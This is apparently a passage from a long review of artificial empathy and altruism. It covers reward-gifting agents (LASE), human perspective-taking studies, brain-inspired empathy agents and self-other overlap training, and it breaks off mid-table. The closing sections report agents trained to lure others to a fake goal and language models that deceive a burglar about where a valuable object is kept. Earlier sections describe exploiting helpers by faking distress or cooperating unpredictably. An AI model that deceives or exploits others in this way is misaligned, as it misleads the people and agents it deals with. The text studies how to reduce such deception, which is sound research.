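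Suppose there are four agents, and one of them expects a return of 10 if its neighbour cleans and 4 if it doesn't. The agent thinks there is a 25% chance that the neighbour will clean, so its average expected return is 5.5. If the neighbour cleans, the expected return is 4.5 above that average. Dividing 4.5 by the number of other agents (3) times the gap between the two returns (6) gives 25%, the share of its own reward that the agent gives the neighbour at that step. If the agent had thought cleaning 75% likely, it would have given only about 8%. If the neighbour doesn't clean, the agent gives it nothing.

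The gift leaves the giver's account, so the group's total doesn't change. Each agent then learns to maximize what it keeps plus what it receives:

total reward = share kept × own reward + gifts from others

When an agent gives away a share of its reward, the recipient gains a stake in the giver's reward, but the giver doesn't gain one in the recipient's. In Clean Up, the cleaner has a stake in its neighbours' harvest because they give it part of their reward. The neighbours therefore set the weight on their own welfare in the cleaner's objective, which makes LASE closer to a system of wages than to what people usually mean by empathy.

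### How well the gifts work

Kong and colleagues tested LASE in five games. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two LASE agents learned to cooperate about 93% of the time, while ordinary selfish agents learned to defect. In a stag hunt and a game about clearing snowdrifts, LASE groups came close to the maximum totals of 20 and 120. They also cooperated in Clean Up and in a coin game where an agent earns 1 point by taking the other player's coin, but that player loses 2. Agents trained directly on the group's total did better in every game except the stag hunt. In that game, an agent leaves once it has hunted and gets no credit for later catches, which probably led these agents to wait too long.

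In a larger, eight-player version of Clean Up, LASE groups earned 56.5 points, compared with 20.8 for inequity-averse agents and 0.1 for selfish ones. The advantage was much smaller in a larger snowdrift game, with scores of 232.6 and 227.8.

To test resistance to free riders, Kong and colleagues put one LASE agent into Clean Up with three partners that followed fixed rules. The agent gave the largest share of its reward to the partner that always cleaned, less to one that acted at random, and the least to one that only collected apples. In another test, with three selfish learners as partners, a LASE agent got one of them to clean by sharing its reward. The group did about as well with an agent trained on the group's total reward, but that agent did all the cleaning itself and earned nothing.

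Perspective-taking contributed little to this success. When Kong and colleagues replaced the predictions with the assumption that partners choose at random, performance fell only slightly. The main difference was that the agents gave more, with an average gifting weight in Clean Up of 0.457 without perspective-taking and 0.346 with it. The weight was lower still, at 0.295, when the agents received their partners' real observations instead of imagining them.

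A LASE agent gives less to a partner whose help it can predict. In the two-player game, the gift share for cooperating is 1 minus the predicted probability of cooperation. A partner predicted to cooperate with 93% probability gets 7%, and one predicted to cooperate with certainty gets nothing. The fixed-rule cleaner got the largest gifts, so the LASE agent presumably couldn't predict its moves very well.

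This also allows a cleverer free rider than the ones in the tests. Suppose a LASE agent keeps cooperating and accurately predicts how often its partner cooperates, while the partner shares nothing. With Kong and colleagues' payoffs, a partner that always cooperates earns 1.00 per round and one that always defects earns 1.20. A partner that cooperates 40% of the time earns 1.36, because its occasional help is surprising enough that the LASE agent gives it large gifts.

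Two of the LASE researchers have since worked on punishment. In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026), each agent learns which of a partner's actions would hurt it most. It then gives up some of its own reward to penalise the partner for those actions, and does so less often if past penalties haven't changed the partner's behaviour. Groups earned 24.6 points in the coin game with this method and 0.01 without the network that identifies harmful actions. Removing the adjustment for past results hardly changed the totals, but these totals leave out the reward agents give up to punish, which the adjustment is meant to reduce.

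In LASE, the designers' formula determines every gift an agent makes, and the policy that the agent learns controls only its moves in the game. The agents are autonomous in the sense that no central controller tells them whom to reward, and each responds to its own experience.

### Someone who cannot repay

A stranger trapped in a vat has never helped the agent and may never be able to. Of the methods in the table, only Tong and colleagues' has been tested on this case. The other entries are predictions based on how each method works.

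| Source of the weight | A partner that only takes | A trapped stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed by the designer, Tong and colleagues | Still gets help | Gets help |
| Shared genes, Rosseau and colleagues | Still gets help if related closely enough | Gets help unless the two share too few genes |
| Importance of tasks, Butler and Egerstedt | Still gets help if its task is important enough | Depends on the importance that someone assigned |
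| Evolved for the group's total, Wang and colleagues | Gets much the same treatment as other players | Gets help if freeing such people raised the total during selection |
| Evolved feeding, Taylor-Davies and colleagues | Gets little unless it is offspring | Gets little unless the agent treats it as offspring |
| Gifts for past help, Kong and colleagues | Gets little | Gives the agent no reason to help |

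Low relatedness need not prevent a rescue. The rescue in the earlier example needed a weight of only about one-thousandth, because the agent lost so little and the trapped person gained so much. Sharing one gene in six would be more than enough. Only a stranger with no genes in common would be left in the vat, however little the agent lost by helping.

The evolved motives depend on who was present during selection. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, every player's apples counted towards the group's total. If trapped players had been common and had gone on to harvest apples after their release, selection could have favoured a motive to free them. There would have been no selection pressure to free someone who would never add to the total.

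LASE has a more basic problem with the stranger. Nothing the stranger can do from inside the vat affects the agent, so the highest and lowest Q-values are equal and the formula divides zero by zero. The sensible fix is to set the gift to zero. But if the learned Q-values differ slightly by accident, the program will magnify those errors into gifts of arbitrary size.

A gift wouldn't free the stranger anyway, because it would only give them a share of the agent's points, and they need a vat broken. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025) points out that research on gifting treats gifts as reward signals rather than as transfers of things that others need for their tasks.

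A share of the stranger's reward wouldn't help either, even if the stranger were also a LASE agent. Being freed greatly improves its prospects, so it would give its rescuer a large share. But the formula applies that share only to the reward from the same step, when the stranger has just got out and has probably earned nothing. If it collects ten apples later, the rescuer gets no share of them for the rescue.

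Reputation could give a self-interested agent a reason to help. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), agents built on language models play a donation game in which witnesses gossip about who gave and who didn't, so a donor may benefit later from someone other than the recipient. In one set of runs, agents built on one model cooperated 97% of the time, but those built on another did so only 25% of the time. Even where reputation leads agents to cooperate, it gives an agent no reason to free a stranger when there are no witnesses.

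A simpler solution is to give strangers a starting weight that only bad experiences can lower. The model in *Individual and collective gains from cooperation and reciprocity* (2026) has a rule of this kind, although it concerns cooperation between partners, not rescue. The probability that an agent cooperates combines a fixed disposition, A, with the partner's record:

probability = β × A + (1 − β) × (times the partner cooperated + A/2) / (all past encounters + 1/2)

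Here, β sets how much the fixed disposition counts regardless of the partner's record. With A at 0.8 and β at 0.5, the agent cooperates with a stranger 80% of the time. After the partner defects ten times in a row, the probability falls to about 42%, and it never falls below 40%. The agent therefore treats someone with no record differently from someone with a bad one, whereas LASE gives nothing to either. But the researchers still have to choose A, and a persistent exploiter still gets some help.

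### When conditional giving is altruistic

A LASE gift is altruistic under a purely behavioural definition, because the giver loses part of its reward and the partner benefits. Clavien and Chapuisat's stricter definition also requires that the giver have no foreseeable way to be compensated. LASE gifts don't meet that condition, because they follow a benefit to the giver and encourage the partner to provide more. Kong and colleagues present cooperation as a way for agents to maximize their self-interest, and "reciprocity" is a better name for this behaviour than "altruism".

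Conditional help can still be altruistic. Parents who feed only their own young can be altruistic in the biological sense, because feeding uses their energy and does nothing for their own survival. Someone who helps only people in need is also giving conditionally. Whether help is altruistic depends on whether it is conditional on the recipient's need or on the benefit to the giver.

An agent could also protect itself without requiring help in return, by withdrawing help only from partners that could have helped it and chose not to. LASE already computes most of what this would take. The difference between the highest and lowest Q-values measures how much a partner's choices can affect the agent. If the difference is large, a partner that keeps choosing the worst action is probably a free rider, but if it is close to zero, the agent can infer nothing about the partner's character from its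 failure to help. Kong and colleagues use this difference only to scale the gifts, but an agent could also use it to decide whether to count a partner's record at all. The agent would still need to start with a positive weight on others' welfare, which the designer or selection would have to provide.

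## What studies of people show about perspective-taking and helping

Psychologists infer why people help by varying conditions, such as what people imagine or how easily they can walk away, and observing how helping changes. They can't remove a person's concern for others the way an experimenter can delete an agent's empathy term.

### Helping when it is easy to leave

The best-known account of the motive is the psychologist C. Daniel Batson's empathy-altruism hypothesis, which holds that feeling concern for someone in need produces a desire to relieve that need for its own sake. Batson calls this feeling "empathy", although it is only one of the three components described earlier, empathic concern. He accepts that helpers may also end their own distress, avoid blame or earn praise, but treats these as side effects, whereas egoistic accounts treat one of them as the real goal.

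Batson and colleagues tested the distress account in 1981 with an experiment that *Empathy, Altruism, and Group Identification* describes in detail. Women watched a monitor on which a young woman, Elaine, appeared to receive uncomfortable electric shocks. She seemed unusually sensitive to them, and the experimenters asked each participant to take the remaining shocks for her. Some participants would have to keep watching if they refused, while others were free to leave. If people help to relieve their own discomfort, they should help less when they can leave, because leaving also relieves it. Being free to leave should not reduce helping among people who want Elaine to be better off, because leaving does nothing for her.

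The experimenters also told participants that Elaine's values and interests were either very similar to their own or very different, because they assumed similarity would arouse concern. *The Development of Altruism with Special Reference to Human Relationships* reports that when Elaine seemed different, 64% of participants took her place if they would otherwise have to watch, but only 18% did so if they could leave. When she seemed similar, 82% took her place if they would otherwise have to watch and 91% did so if they could leave, so an easy exit did not reduce helping.

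Batson predicted this pattern, but the groups were small. All four percentages are consistent with groups of 11 people, and if so, the difference between 82% and 91% is one participant. The design also rules out only helping to relieve distress that would end when the participant left. Someone who expected to keep feeling guilty after leaving would help in both conditions for a selfish reason.

Distress doesn't always lead to helping, either. *Why help others*, a 2023 review covering rodents, nonhuman primates, toddlers and adults, describes a disagreement about its effect. Helping can relieve distress by removing its cause, but some researchers think distressed individuals are more inclined to flee. Concern has limits too. According to *What is Sympathy*, a 2022 review, sympathetic people tend to help even when they could easily leave, as long as helping doesn't demand too much of them.

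The National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009) defends the empathy-altruism hypothesis and concludes that people can care about others as well as themselves. It suggests that this care may come from extending to strangers the parental instinct that keeps children alive. If so, imagining a stranger's situation directs an existing motive toward the stranger rather than creating a new one.

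### Whether helpers see themselves in the other person

According to the main rival explanation, concern and helping go together, but the helping is not selfless. Cialdini, Brown and colleagues (1997) argued in *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship* that the conditions that arouse concern also make people feel that the other person is partly themselves, an overlap they called "oneness". On their account, someone who helps a close friend is partly helping herself, and concern is mostly an emotional signal of how close the two are.

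They measured both feelings in three studies. Concern predicted willingness to help, but this effect disappeared when the analysis included oneness. In the same year, Neuberg, Cialdini and colleagues argued in *Does Empathy Lead to Anything More Than Superficial Helping* that to test for altruism properly, researchers should list the plausible selfish motives, measure each one reliably, and check whether concern still predicts helping after removing their effects. Maner, Luce and colleagues (2002) used this approach in an experiment with perspective-taking instructions, reported in *The effects of perspective taking on motivations for helping*. Concern and helping were related at first, but after controlling for other motives, the researchers concluded that there was "still no evidence for altruism".

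This is a serious challenge to the Elaine experiment, because a participant who learns that Elaine shares her values may feel closer to Elaine as well as more concerned for her. Giving participants an easy way to leave doesn't separate the effects of closeness from those of concern.

Statistical control can't fully separate concern from oneness either. If the same information raises both feelings, the two questionnaires will overlap, and the analysis will tend to attribute more of the helping to whichever feeling is measured more precisely. Concern could also cause oneness, or oneness could cause concern, and the correlations would be much the same.

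It is also debatable whether helping out of oneness is selfish. A woman who takes Elaine's shocks feels them in her own body, however much of herself she sees in Elaine. Helping leaves her worse off in every ordinary sense, so her act is self-interested only if her "self" includes Elaine.

### Imagining the other and imagining oneself

People can take another's perspective by imagining either how that person feels or how they themselves would feel in that person's place. In *Perspective Taking*, Batson, Early and Salvarani (1997) played undergraduates a radio interview with a young woman in serious need. The researchers had invented the interview but presented it as real. They told a third of the students to imagine how the woman felt, a third to imagine how they themselves would feel in her place, and a third to listen objectively.

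Both kinds of imagining evoked concern, but imagining oneself in the woman's situation also evoked personal distress. This matters for helping because a listener who is upset on their own account can feel better by switching off the radio, without helping the woman.

McAuliffe, Carter, Berhane and colleagues (2020), in *Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering*, combined studies of perspective-taking instructions and listed the size of each effect. In the radio study, the students who imagined themselves reported more concern than those who imagined the woman, by 0.36 standard deviations. With only 20 students in each group, this difference could easily be due to chance. Across 19 comparisons of the two instructions, imagining the other person produced more concern, but only by 0.12 standard deviations.

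Most of the agents described earlier do something closer to imagining themselves in the other's position, because they rate that position by what they have learned from their own experience. This is true even of Tong and colleagues' agent, despite its random goals. Agents that infer the other's goals, such as those of Raileanu and colleagues, come closer to imagining the other's perspective.

The choice between these two ways of imagining affects which emotions people feel. These agents have no emotions, so the choice mainly determines how large the projection error is.

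Imagining oneself in another's place does not consistently lead people to behave well. In *As you would have them do unto you* (Batson, Lishner and colleagues, 2003), participants assigned themselves and another person to two tasks, one clearly more attractive than the other. Imagining themselves in the other person's place had little effect on their choices. It had more effect in a second experiment, where participants began with a clear advantage over the other person.

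### How much concern people feel without instructions

Most experiments on perspective-taking and helping compare people told to imagine someone's feelings with people told to remain objective. A difference between the groups could mean that imagining raises concern, that trying to be objective lowers it, or both. Researchers can tell which only by including a third group that gets no instructions.

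McAuliffe and colleagues collected 177 effect sizes from 85 papers, including unpublished work, and separated these comparisons. The table gives the difference in reported concern, in standard deviations, before any correction for publication bias. A positive number means people reported more concern under the instruction named first.

| Instructions compared | Number of comparisons | Difference in concern | 95% interval |
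|---|---|---|---|
| Imagine the other, no instructions | 18 | 0.08 | −0.02 to 0.17 |
| No instructions, remain objective | 13 | 0.45 | 0.35 to 0.55 |
| Imagine the other, remain objective | 107 | 0.68 | 0.61 to 0.76 |
| Imagine oneself, remain objective | 17 | 0.56 | 0.37 to 0.75 |

Telling people to imagine the other's feelings made almost no difference compared with telling them nothing. Most of the effect in the older experiments seems to come from the group that tried to be objective. Only three studies compared imagining oneself in the other's situation with no instructions, which was too few to combine. Their effects were 0.06, 0.08 and −0.21.

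The figure of 0.68 is probably too high. The first two rows add up to only 0.53, and 84% of the 107 comparisons were statistically significant, more than one would expect from studies of their size. McAuliffe and colleagues applied nine estimation methods to this comparison, most of which try to correct for bias, and got estimates from 0.05 to 0.68. When they compared imagining the other with no instructions, all nine estimates were close to zero.

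The researchers interpret the results as evidence that people empathize spontaneously. In a preregistered 2018 experiment, participants who received no instructions already rated their concern at 5.67 on a scale from 1 to 7, and those who tried to remain objective still averaged 5.07.

Even the drop to 5.07 doesn't show the effect of perspective-taking alone, because the typical instruction tells people to remain "objective and detached" as well as not to imagine what the person has been through. They may report less concern because they have stopped imagining the person's feelings, or because they are holding back their own.

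The studies also have a narrow range. Most participants were students in North America or Western Europe, and the person in need was often a single individual who was not obviously from a different group. When the person clearly belonged to an outgroup, imagining their feelings seemed to reduce concern slightly, but McAuliffe and colleagues, who measured concern rather than helping, think this result is a fluke. They also point out that compassion training programmes have increased helping, so people may be capable of more concern than a one-line instruction can bring out.

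### Understanding and helping in children

Children with a better theory of mind are only slightly more helpful, which suggests that understanding others does not reliably lead to helping them. *Theory of mind and prosocial behavior in childhood* (Imuta, Henry and colleagues, 2016) combined 76 studies of 6,432 children between the ages of 2 and 12. It found a correlation of 0.19 between theory of mind and prosocial behaviour, which includes acts such as helping, sharing and comforting.

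A correlation of that size means differences in theory of mind account for about 3.6% of the variation in prosocial behaviour. If both follow a bell curve, about 56 of every 100 children with above-average theory of mind would also be above average in prosocial behaviour, compared with 50 if there were no link. The link is real, but knowing a particular child's theory of mind does little to help predict how helpful that child will be.

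The correlation doesn't establish that understanding others causes children to help them. Children who often play and share get more practice at working out what others think, and both abilities can improve with age. Qiu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Theory of mind, empathy, and prosocial behavior in children and adolescent*, returned to the question because earlier findings were mixed. They treat theory of mind and empathy as separate influences on prosocial behaviour. This is sensible because when a study measures only one, some of the effect attributed to it may come from the other.

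We would expect a weak link if understanding others is useful for many purposes. A child who can tell what a classmate wants can offer it, hide it or trade it for something better.

### Imagining and asking

Even if the motive comes from elsewhere, perspective-taking might still improve the estimate. Most people assume that it does. Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018), in *Perspective Mistaking*, described several tests of social judgement to 336 people and asked whether people told to imagine themselves in the other person's position would do better than people given no instructions. About 68% chose the perspective-takers and 16% chose the group without instructions.

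Eyal and colleagues then ran 25 experiments in which participants judged emotions from faces, eyes and postures, tried to spot fake smiles and lies, or predicted the preferences of strangers, friends and spouses. Overall, those who took the other person's perspective were slightly less accurate than those given no instructions, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.13 to 0.32). The loss was not consistent across experiments, so it is safer to conclude that perspective-taking doesn't help with these judgements than that it harms them.

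Perspective-taking made people less egocentric on some tests, but not necessarily more accurate. A person who stops assuming that others think as she does needs a better basis for judging what they think, and imagination draws only on what she already knows or believes. Assuming that others think alike can even work better. Eyal and colleagues cite a 1987 study in which married people would have predicted each other's preferences more accurately if they had given their own.

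The last experiment also tested asking the other person directly. In each of 104 couples, one partner predicted how far the other would agree with 20 statements, on a seven-point scale. One group first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were the partner. Others spent five minutes asking their partner about some or all of the statements, then made their predictions separately. The table shows how many predictions were exactly right and how many the predictors thought were right.

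| Strategy | Predictions exactly right | Predictors' own estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever seemed best | 4.90 | 12.60 |
| Imagining the partner's day | 3.95 | 13.48 |
| Asking about the even-numbered statements | 7.43 | 14.45 |
| Asking about the odd-numbered statements | 6.35 | 13.53 |
| Asking about all of them | 8.60 | 14.80 |

Random guessing would get about 2.9 right, so the people who imagined their partner's day did only slightly better than chance on this measure, even though their relationships had lasted ten years on average. Asking improved accuracy only on the statements the couple had discussed. Participants who asked were told most of the answer, but they barely noticed the advantage. Confidence hardly differed between strategies and wasn't related to accuracy.

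The control groups were also thinking about the other person, because the task required it. Eyal and colleagues allow that perspective-taking might have a larger effect on someone who would otherwise not consider the other person at all, such as a politician who knows what citizens think but forgets it when drafting a policy. Perspective-taking would help the politician use that knowledge, but would not make it more accurate.

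In four studies of how well people recognize others' emotions, Israelashvili, Sauter and Fischer (2020, *Different faces of empathy*) found that feeling one has had a similar experience disrupts the recognition of negative emotions. A plausible reason is that people remember their own reaction and attribute it to the other person. Tong and colleagues' agent relies on this kind of experience, since it learns what a vat is like by being trapped in one.

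### When considering others makes people take more

In a competition, thinking about what others want can make people behave worse. In *When perspective taking increases taking*, Epley, Caruso and Bazerman (2006) studied how groups divide a scarce resource. The Program on Negotiation's *The Darker Side of Perspective Taking* reports that half the participants said how much it would be fair for them to take, while the other half first thought about what would be fair for the others and then wrote down a fair amount for each party.

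Compared with people who had thought only of themselves, those who had considered the others said that a smaller share would be fair for themselves, but then took more. Considering the others had made their judgement less self-centred but their behaviour more selfish, which Epley and colleagues call reactive egoism.

In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Perspective Taking in Groups*, a chapter from the same year, the same three researchers suggest as an explanation that perspective-taking can bring to mind cynical theories of how others will behave, particularly in competition. Someone who expects the rest of the group to take what they can will try to do so first. Eyal and colleagues report, however, that negotiators in the 2006 experiments who adopted an opponent's perspective overestimated how selfish the opponent would be.

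A related problem is that people tend to claim too much credit for shared work. Caruso, Epley and Bazerman (2006) found that group members claimed less credit when they thought about each other's contributions. However, doing so also made those who had contributed a great deal notice how little the others had done, and left them less satisfied.

Perspective-taking doesn't always have these effects in a negotiation. Eyal and colleagues cite research in which it improved coordination and left both sides better off, in situations where focusing only on their own interests would have hurt everyone.

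### Which findings apply to agents

The finding about accuracy applies most directly, because it concerns information rather than feeling. In the earlier example of two locked rooms, the helper could learn which door to open by asking the neighbour one question, but not by imagining itself in the hall. However, Eyal and colleagues point out that people don't always know their own minds or tell the truth. A neighbour that gets help by claiming to need it also has a reason to exaggerate.

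The 1987 study of married couples also has a parallel in agents. Using one's own values in place of someone else's works well when the two are alike, as they are in most of the experiments by Mohamed and colleagues. An agent would need some evidence of how similar the other is before deciding how much to rely on its own values.

Whether reactive egoism would appear in an agent depends on its objective. In the Prisoner's Dilemma of Albarracin and colleagues, an agent with a fixed weight on its partner's payoff becomes *more* willing to cooperate when it expects the partner to defect. The people in the 2006 experiments reacted to expected selfishness in the opposite way, as if their weight on others depended on how they thought the others would act. If a designer copied this conditional weight to protect an agent against free riders, the agent could also withdraw help from partners that had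 done nothing wrong, because it predicted that they would act selfishly.

McAuliffe and colleagues' participants already felt spontaneous concern, but Tong and colleagues' agents have none without the empathy term. People who help after imagining someone's feelings in an experiment may have cared beforehand, so their helping is poor evidence that the same imagining would make an agent help.

In people, the contrast between concern and distress depends on emotion, but a reward formula can reproduce its consequences. Under Tong and colleagues' formula, an agent that walks away from an occupied vat gains nothing from the empathy term, because the person's position hasn't changed. Yoshida and Man's food-sharing agents are more like the distressed observers who watched Elaine. The agent with the food adds half of its hungry partner's drive, or 1.5 points, to its own. Feeding the partner removes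 about 1.47 of those points. If the agent could block the partner's signal instead, and a blocked signal counted as zero, it would remove all 1.5 points and keep the food. Adding that action to the task would give the agents an equivalent of the easy exit.

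## Shared self and other representations in neural networks and language models

In most of the methods described so far, an agent estimates its own prospects and another's separately, and a weight determines how much the other's prospects count. Some researchers instead want the network to represent itself and others with the same internal activity, so that another's trouble triggers the same response as the agent's own. If this worked, the agent might not need a separate reason to care, because it already has a reason to end its own trouble.

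The idea of shared self and other representations comes from research on mirror neurons, brain cells that fire both when an animal performs an action and when it sees another animal perform it. Neuroscientists first found them in macaque monkeys in the early 1990s, and some think similar cells contribute to human empathy.

### Distress that passes between agents

*Building Altruistic and Moral AI Agent with Brain-inspired Emotional Empathy Mechanisms* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that learns what distress looks like from its own distress. The agent is a spiking neural network with separate groups of units for emotion, movement and perception. Tong and Lu, who led the vat experiments, also worked on this paper.

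The agent first explores a grid alone. When it runs into danger, its distress units fire and it sees its own colour change from green to red. Connections between units that fire close together in time grow stronger, so the network learns to associate red with distress. When the agent later sees another agent turn red, its own distress units fire.

These units suppress another group that plays the part of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in learning from reward. The agent then computes an intrinsic reward:

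empathy reward = 30 × (dopamine units' firing rate − expected rate)

After every step, the expected rate moves a fifth of the way towards the actual one. When the other agent's distress ends, the dopamine units fire more than expected and the reward is positive. The agent adds this to its task reward, as Tong and colleagues' agent does with its empathy term. The main difference is that the estimate comes from this agent's distress units instead of from Q-values for the other's position.

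The researchers still decided how much weight to give the estimate. They set the multiplier to 30 and wanted altruism to take priority over the agent's task, following the principle "Never remaining indifferent to others in distress."

The formula compares the firing rate with an expected rate that keeps adjusting, so the agent gets used to another's distress. Suppose the dopamine units fire at a rate of 1 normally and 0 during distress. If the agent ends the distress after one step, the expected rate has fallen only to 0.8, and the immediate reward is 30 × 0.2 = 6. After ten steps the expected rate is about 0.11, so the reward for the same rescue is about 27. Over a long enough episode, the penalties the agent receives while it waits cancel this advantage, but the learning rule mainly credits the most recent action. Taken literally, the formula could therefore reinforce slow rescues more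 strongly than quick ones. In the path that Zhao and colleagues illustrate, however, the agent turns back as soon as the other is in distress.

### How responsive the distress units have to be

In the rescue test, the agent loses 1 point per step and gains 10 for reaching its own goal. Reaching another square ends the second agent's distress. Zhao and colleagues varied what they call the empathy level by adding connections that inhibit the distress units, which respond fully at 100% and not at all at 0%.

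After training, an agent at 95% performed the rescue in every episode. At 70% it did so in five to nine episodes out of ten, at 45% in three to six, and at 10% in none. Distance hardly affected agents at 80% or above, while agents at intermediate levels helped mostly when the rescue square was close. An agent at 0% went to its own goal four squares away, even though the rescue square was only two away.

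Agents began to help when the empathy reward made up 47.3% of the combined empathy and task reward. If the task reward here is the 10 points for reaching the goal, relieving the other's distress had to earn about 9 points. Agents that ignored the other lost about 5 points to steps, and agents with a 95% empathy share lost about 12 in a later test, so a rescue probably took around seven extra steps. The threshold is therefore roughly what one would expect if agents weighed the reward for relief against the points lost on the detour.

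The empathy level is effectively an other-regarding weight, but it also controls what the agent knows. The agent observes its own distress signal as part of the state, so silencing the distress units removes both the information that someone is in trouble and the reward for helping. The test can't show which loss kept an agent from helping. Yoshida and Man separated the two and found that seeing a partner's need had no effect unless that need was coupled to the agent's own.

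Zhao and colleagues also report that agents with higher empathy levels have a stronger preference for altruism, and say this agrees with psychological experiments on people. But they define the preference as the empathy reward's share of the total, and the empathy reward depends on how strongly the distress units fire. The correlation follows from the definitions, so it provides little independent support for the model.

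### Clearing snow and faking distress

Zhao and colleagues next placed three agents in a game with ten snowdrifts. When one agent clears a drift, all three gain 6 points and the agent that cleared it loses 4. Groups at an empathy level of 0% cleared 0.3 drifts on average, groups at 50% cleared 4.6, and groups at 75% or 100% cleared about 8.5. Groups of agents that shared their rewards cleared 6.7, groups of inequity-averse agents 6.2, and groups of Empathic DQN agents 4.6.

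Ordinary DQN agents, which have no concern for others, cleared 4.3 drifts, while the zero-empathy agents cleared almost none. An agent that clears a drift still gains 2 points overall, so a competent selfish agent should prefer clearing it to leaving it there for good. The zero-empathy agents therefore failed partly at pursuing their own interests, and some of the improvement at higher empathy levels may come from better learning, which makes the result harder to interpret. The other methods also differ in both learning algorithm and social motive.

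Agents at intermediate levels adapted to their partners. An agent at 75% cleared fewer drifts when its partner was at 100% and cleared most of them. With a partner at 50%, it often waited until the partner had cleared a drift and shown distress at doing so, then cleared one itself. With partners that rarely cleared anything, it worked almost as steadily as an agent at 100%.

An agent that reacts to visible distress is easy to exploit. Zhao and colleagues had the second agent in the rescue grid fake distress half the time. Over ten trials of up to 100 steps, the helper made 124 genuine rescues and 63 unnecessary ones, and it reached its own goal in only four trials. They then made the helper check whether the other agent was in the kind of surroundings where the helper itself had been in distress. With this check, the helper was never fooled and reached its goal in all ten trials.

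Here perspective-taking improves the estimate by letting the agent reject a signal that doesn't fit the situation. The researchers acknowledge that the deception was crude. A more capable deceiver could wait to send its signal until it was somewhere dangerous. The check would also reject a genuine plea from someone suffering in a way the agent had never experienced.

In a demonstration with two small humanoid robots, one robot learned about injury from its own arm, then called out "Stop it!" when someone bent the other robot's arm. The experimenters passed the other robot's joint signals directly to the first robot's perception units, so it didn't have to work out from a camera image what was happening to another body.

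### Shared units in a small game

Zhao and colleagues designed their agent's pathway from perception to distress. Wyrick (2025), in *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, asked whether shared units would appear without such a design.

Wyrick's networks learned a game in which Frog and Toad cross a scrolling landscape. A player without energy can get stuck, and the landscape stops scrolling until both can move. Frog can hop, jump for a fly to regain energy, leap over rough ground, or help Toad. Helping uses 1 unit of Frog's energy and gives Toad 2.

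The networks learned from labeled examples, not by playing for rewards. Wyrick generated about six million game states and wrote a function to label each with roughly the best action for Frog. Some of the labels were "help", so the training data specified when to help. Helping Toad also benefited Frog, which can't get far while Toad is stuck.

Wyrick looked for shared units by measuring how much each unit's average activity rose when only Frog was in distress and when only Toad was. The smaller of the two increases is the unit's mirror score, so a unit scores high only if its activity rises in both cases. In one network with two hidden layers of 17 units, four first-layer units stood out. One averaged 0.003 when neither player was in distress, about 0.04 when only Toad was, and 0.129 when both were.

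The way the game encodes distress may explain part of this. It represents either player in distress as 9, but a hopping Frog as 4 and a hopping Toad as 5. A unit could respond to both players just by detecting large numbers in that part of the input.

Wyrick followed the shared units' connections forward and found that all four feed strongly into a second-layer unit that drives Frog to leap. Leaping gets Frog past rough ground, so this pathway protects Frog even when Toad is the one in distress.

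Two other pathways lead to helping. One gets its positive input only from units that respond much more to Toad's distress than to Frog's. The second combines these units with three of the shared ones, and Wyrick describes it as a functional counterpart of affective empathy. Multiplying the reported connection strengths by the units' average activity suggests that, when Toad is in distress, the shared units provide about a quarter of the second pathway's positive input, and the units that distinguish Toad from Frog provide the rest.

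The network therefore helps mainly because it can tell that the player in trouble is Toad. This makes sense because the best response to someone else's trouble often differs from the best response to one's own. Frog should jump for a fly if it runs out of energy, but jumping does nothing for Toad. Similarly, an agent beside a vat wouldn't free anybody by doing what it had learned to do inside one, because nothing it did there ever worked.

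Wyrick traced these pathways through the network's weights, which shows how signals could reach each action. To test whether helping depends on the shared units, one could switch them off and count how often the network still helps.

### Training a network to treat self and other alike

Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, train networks to develop shared representations. They give the network an input about itself and a matching input about someone else, then compare the activity inside it:

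overlap loss = average of (activity for self − activity for other)²

Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss, which is the mean squared difference between its activities for an input about the self and an input about the other. If two units have activities of 0.8 and 0.2 for the self and 0.2 and 0.6 for the other, the loss is (0.36 + 0.16)/2 = 0.26. It falls to zero if the activities for the other change to match those for the self, if those for the self change to match those for the other, or if both move to the midpoint. The formula therefore doesn't determine whether the network comes to treat others as it treats itself or to treat itself as it treats others.

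Carauleanu and colleagues first tried the method in a game with a real goal and a fake one. A blue agent knows which goal is real, and a red agent that doesn't know follows the blue agent. The researchers trained one blue agent with a reward for luring the red agent to the fake goal, and another with no reason to deceive. They then trained the deceptive agent for 10,000 more episodes with the overlap loss, keeping the reward for deception. Its behaviour became much closer to the honest agent's.

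The inputs suggest a simpler explanation than empathy. For the "self" input, red was out of blue's sight, and for the "other" input, the researchers added red to the same scene. Lowering the loss therefore trains blue's network to react the same way whether or not red is in view. Blue must account for red's position to lure it into a trap, so an agent that learns to ignore red also stops deceiving it.

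The same explanation fits another of their findings. Average overlap over at least 500 episodes distinguished the original honest agents from the deceptive ones with 100% accuracy. An honest agent that heads straight for the goal has little reason to react to red, so red's presence should change its internal activity less.

In this game, red benefits when blue ignores it, because red can then follow blue to the real goal. Someone who needed blue to stop and help them would not benefit from being ignored. An agent that reacted the same way whether or not a person was in the vat would never make a detour to free them.

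### Honest answers to a burglar

The researchers also applied the method to three language models. They told each model that it was in a house with a burglar called Bob, that one room held a cheap object and another an expensive one, and that it and Bob both wanted to steal the expensive one. Bob then asked where the expensive object was. A response counted as deceptive if the model recommended the room with the cheap object.

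The training prompts came in pairs that differed only in whom they were about. In one, the model intends to steal the object and has to suggest a room to itself. In the other, Bob intends to steal it and the model has to suggest a room to Bob. The overlap loss compared the network's activity on the two prompts at a single layer. The table shows the share of deceptive answers in the burglar story and, after training, in two stories that the training prompts didn't cover. Before training, the models deceived in at least 98.8% of cases in those two stories.

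| Model | Before training | When asked to be honest | After training | Treasure hunt, after training | Escape room, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% | 99.7% | 59.2% |
| Gemma-2-27B-it | 100% | 100% | 9.4% | 0.0% | 6.6% |
| CalmeRys-78B-Orpo-v0.1 | 100% | 100% | 2.7% | 0.0% | 0.5% |

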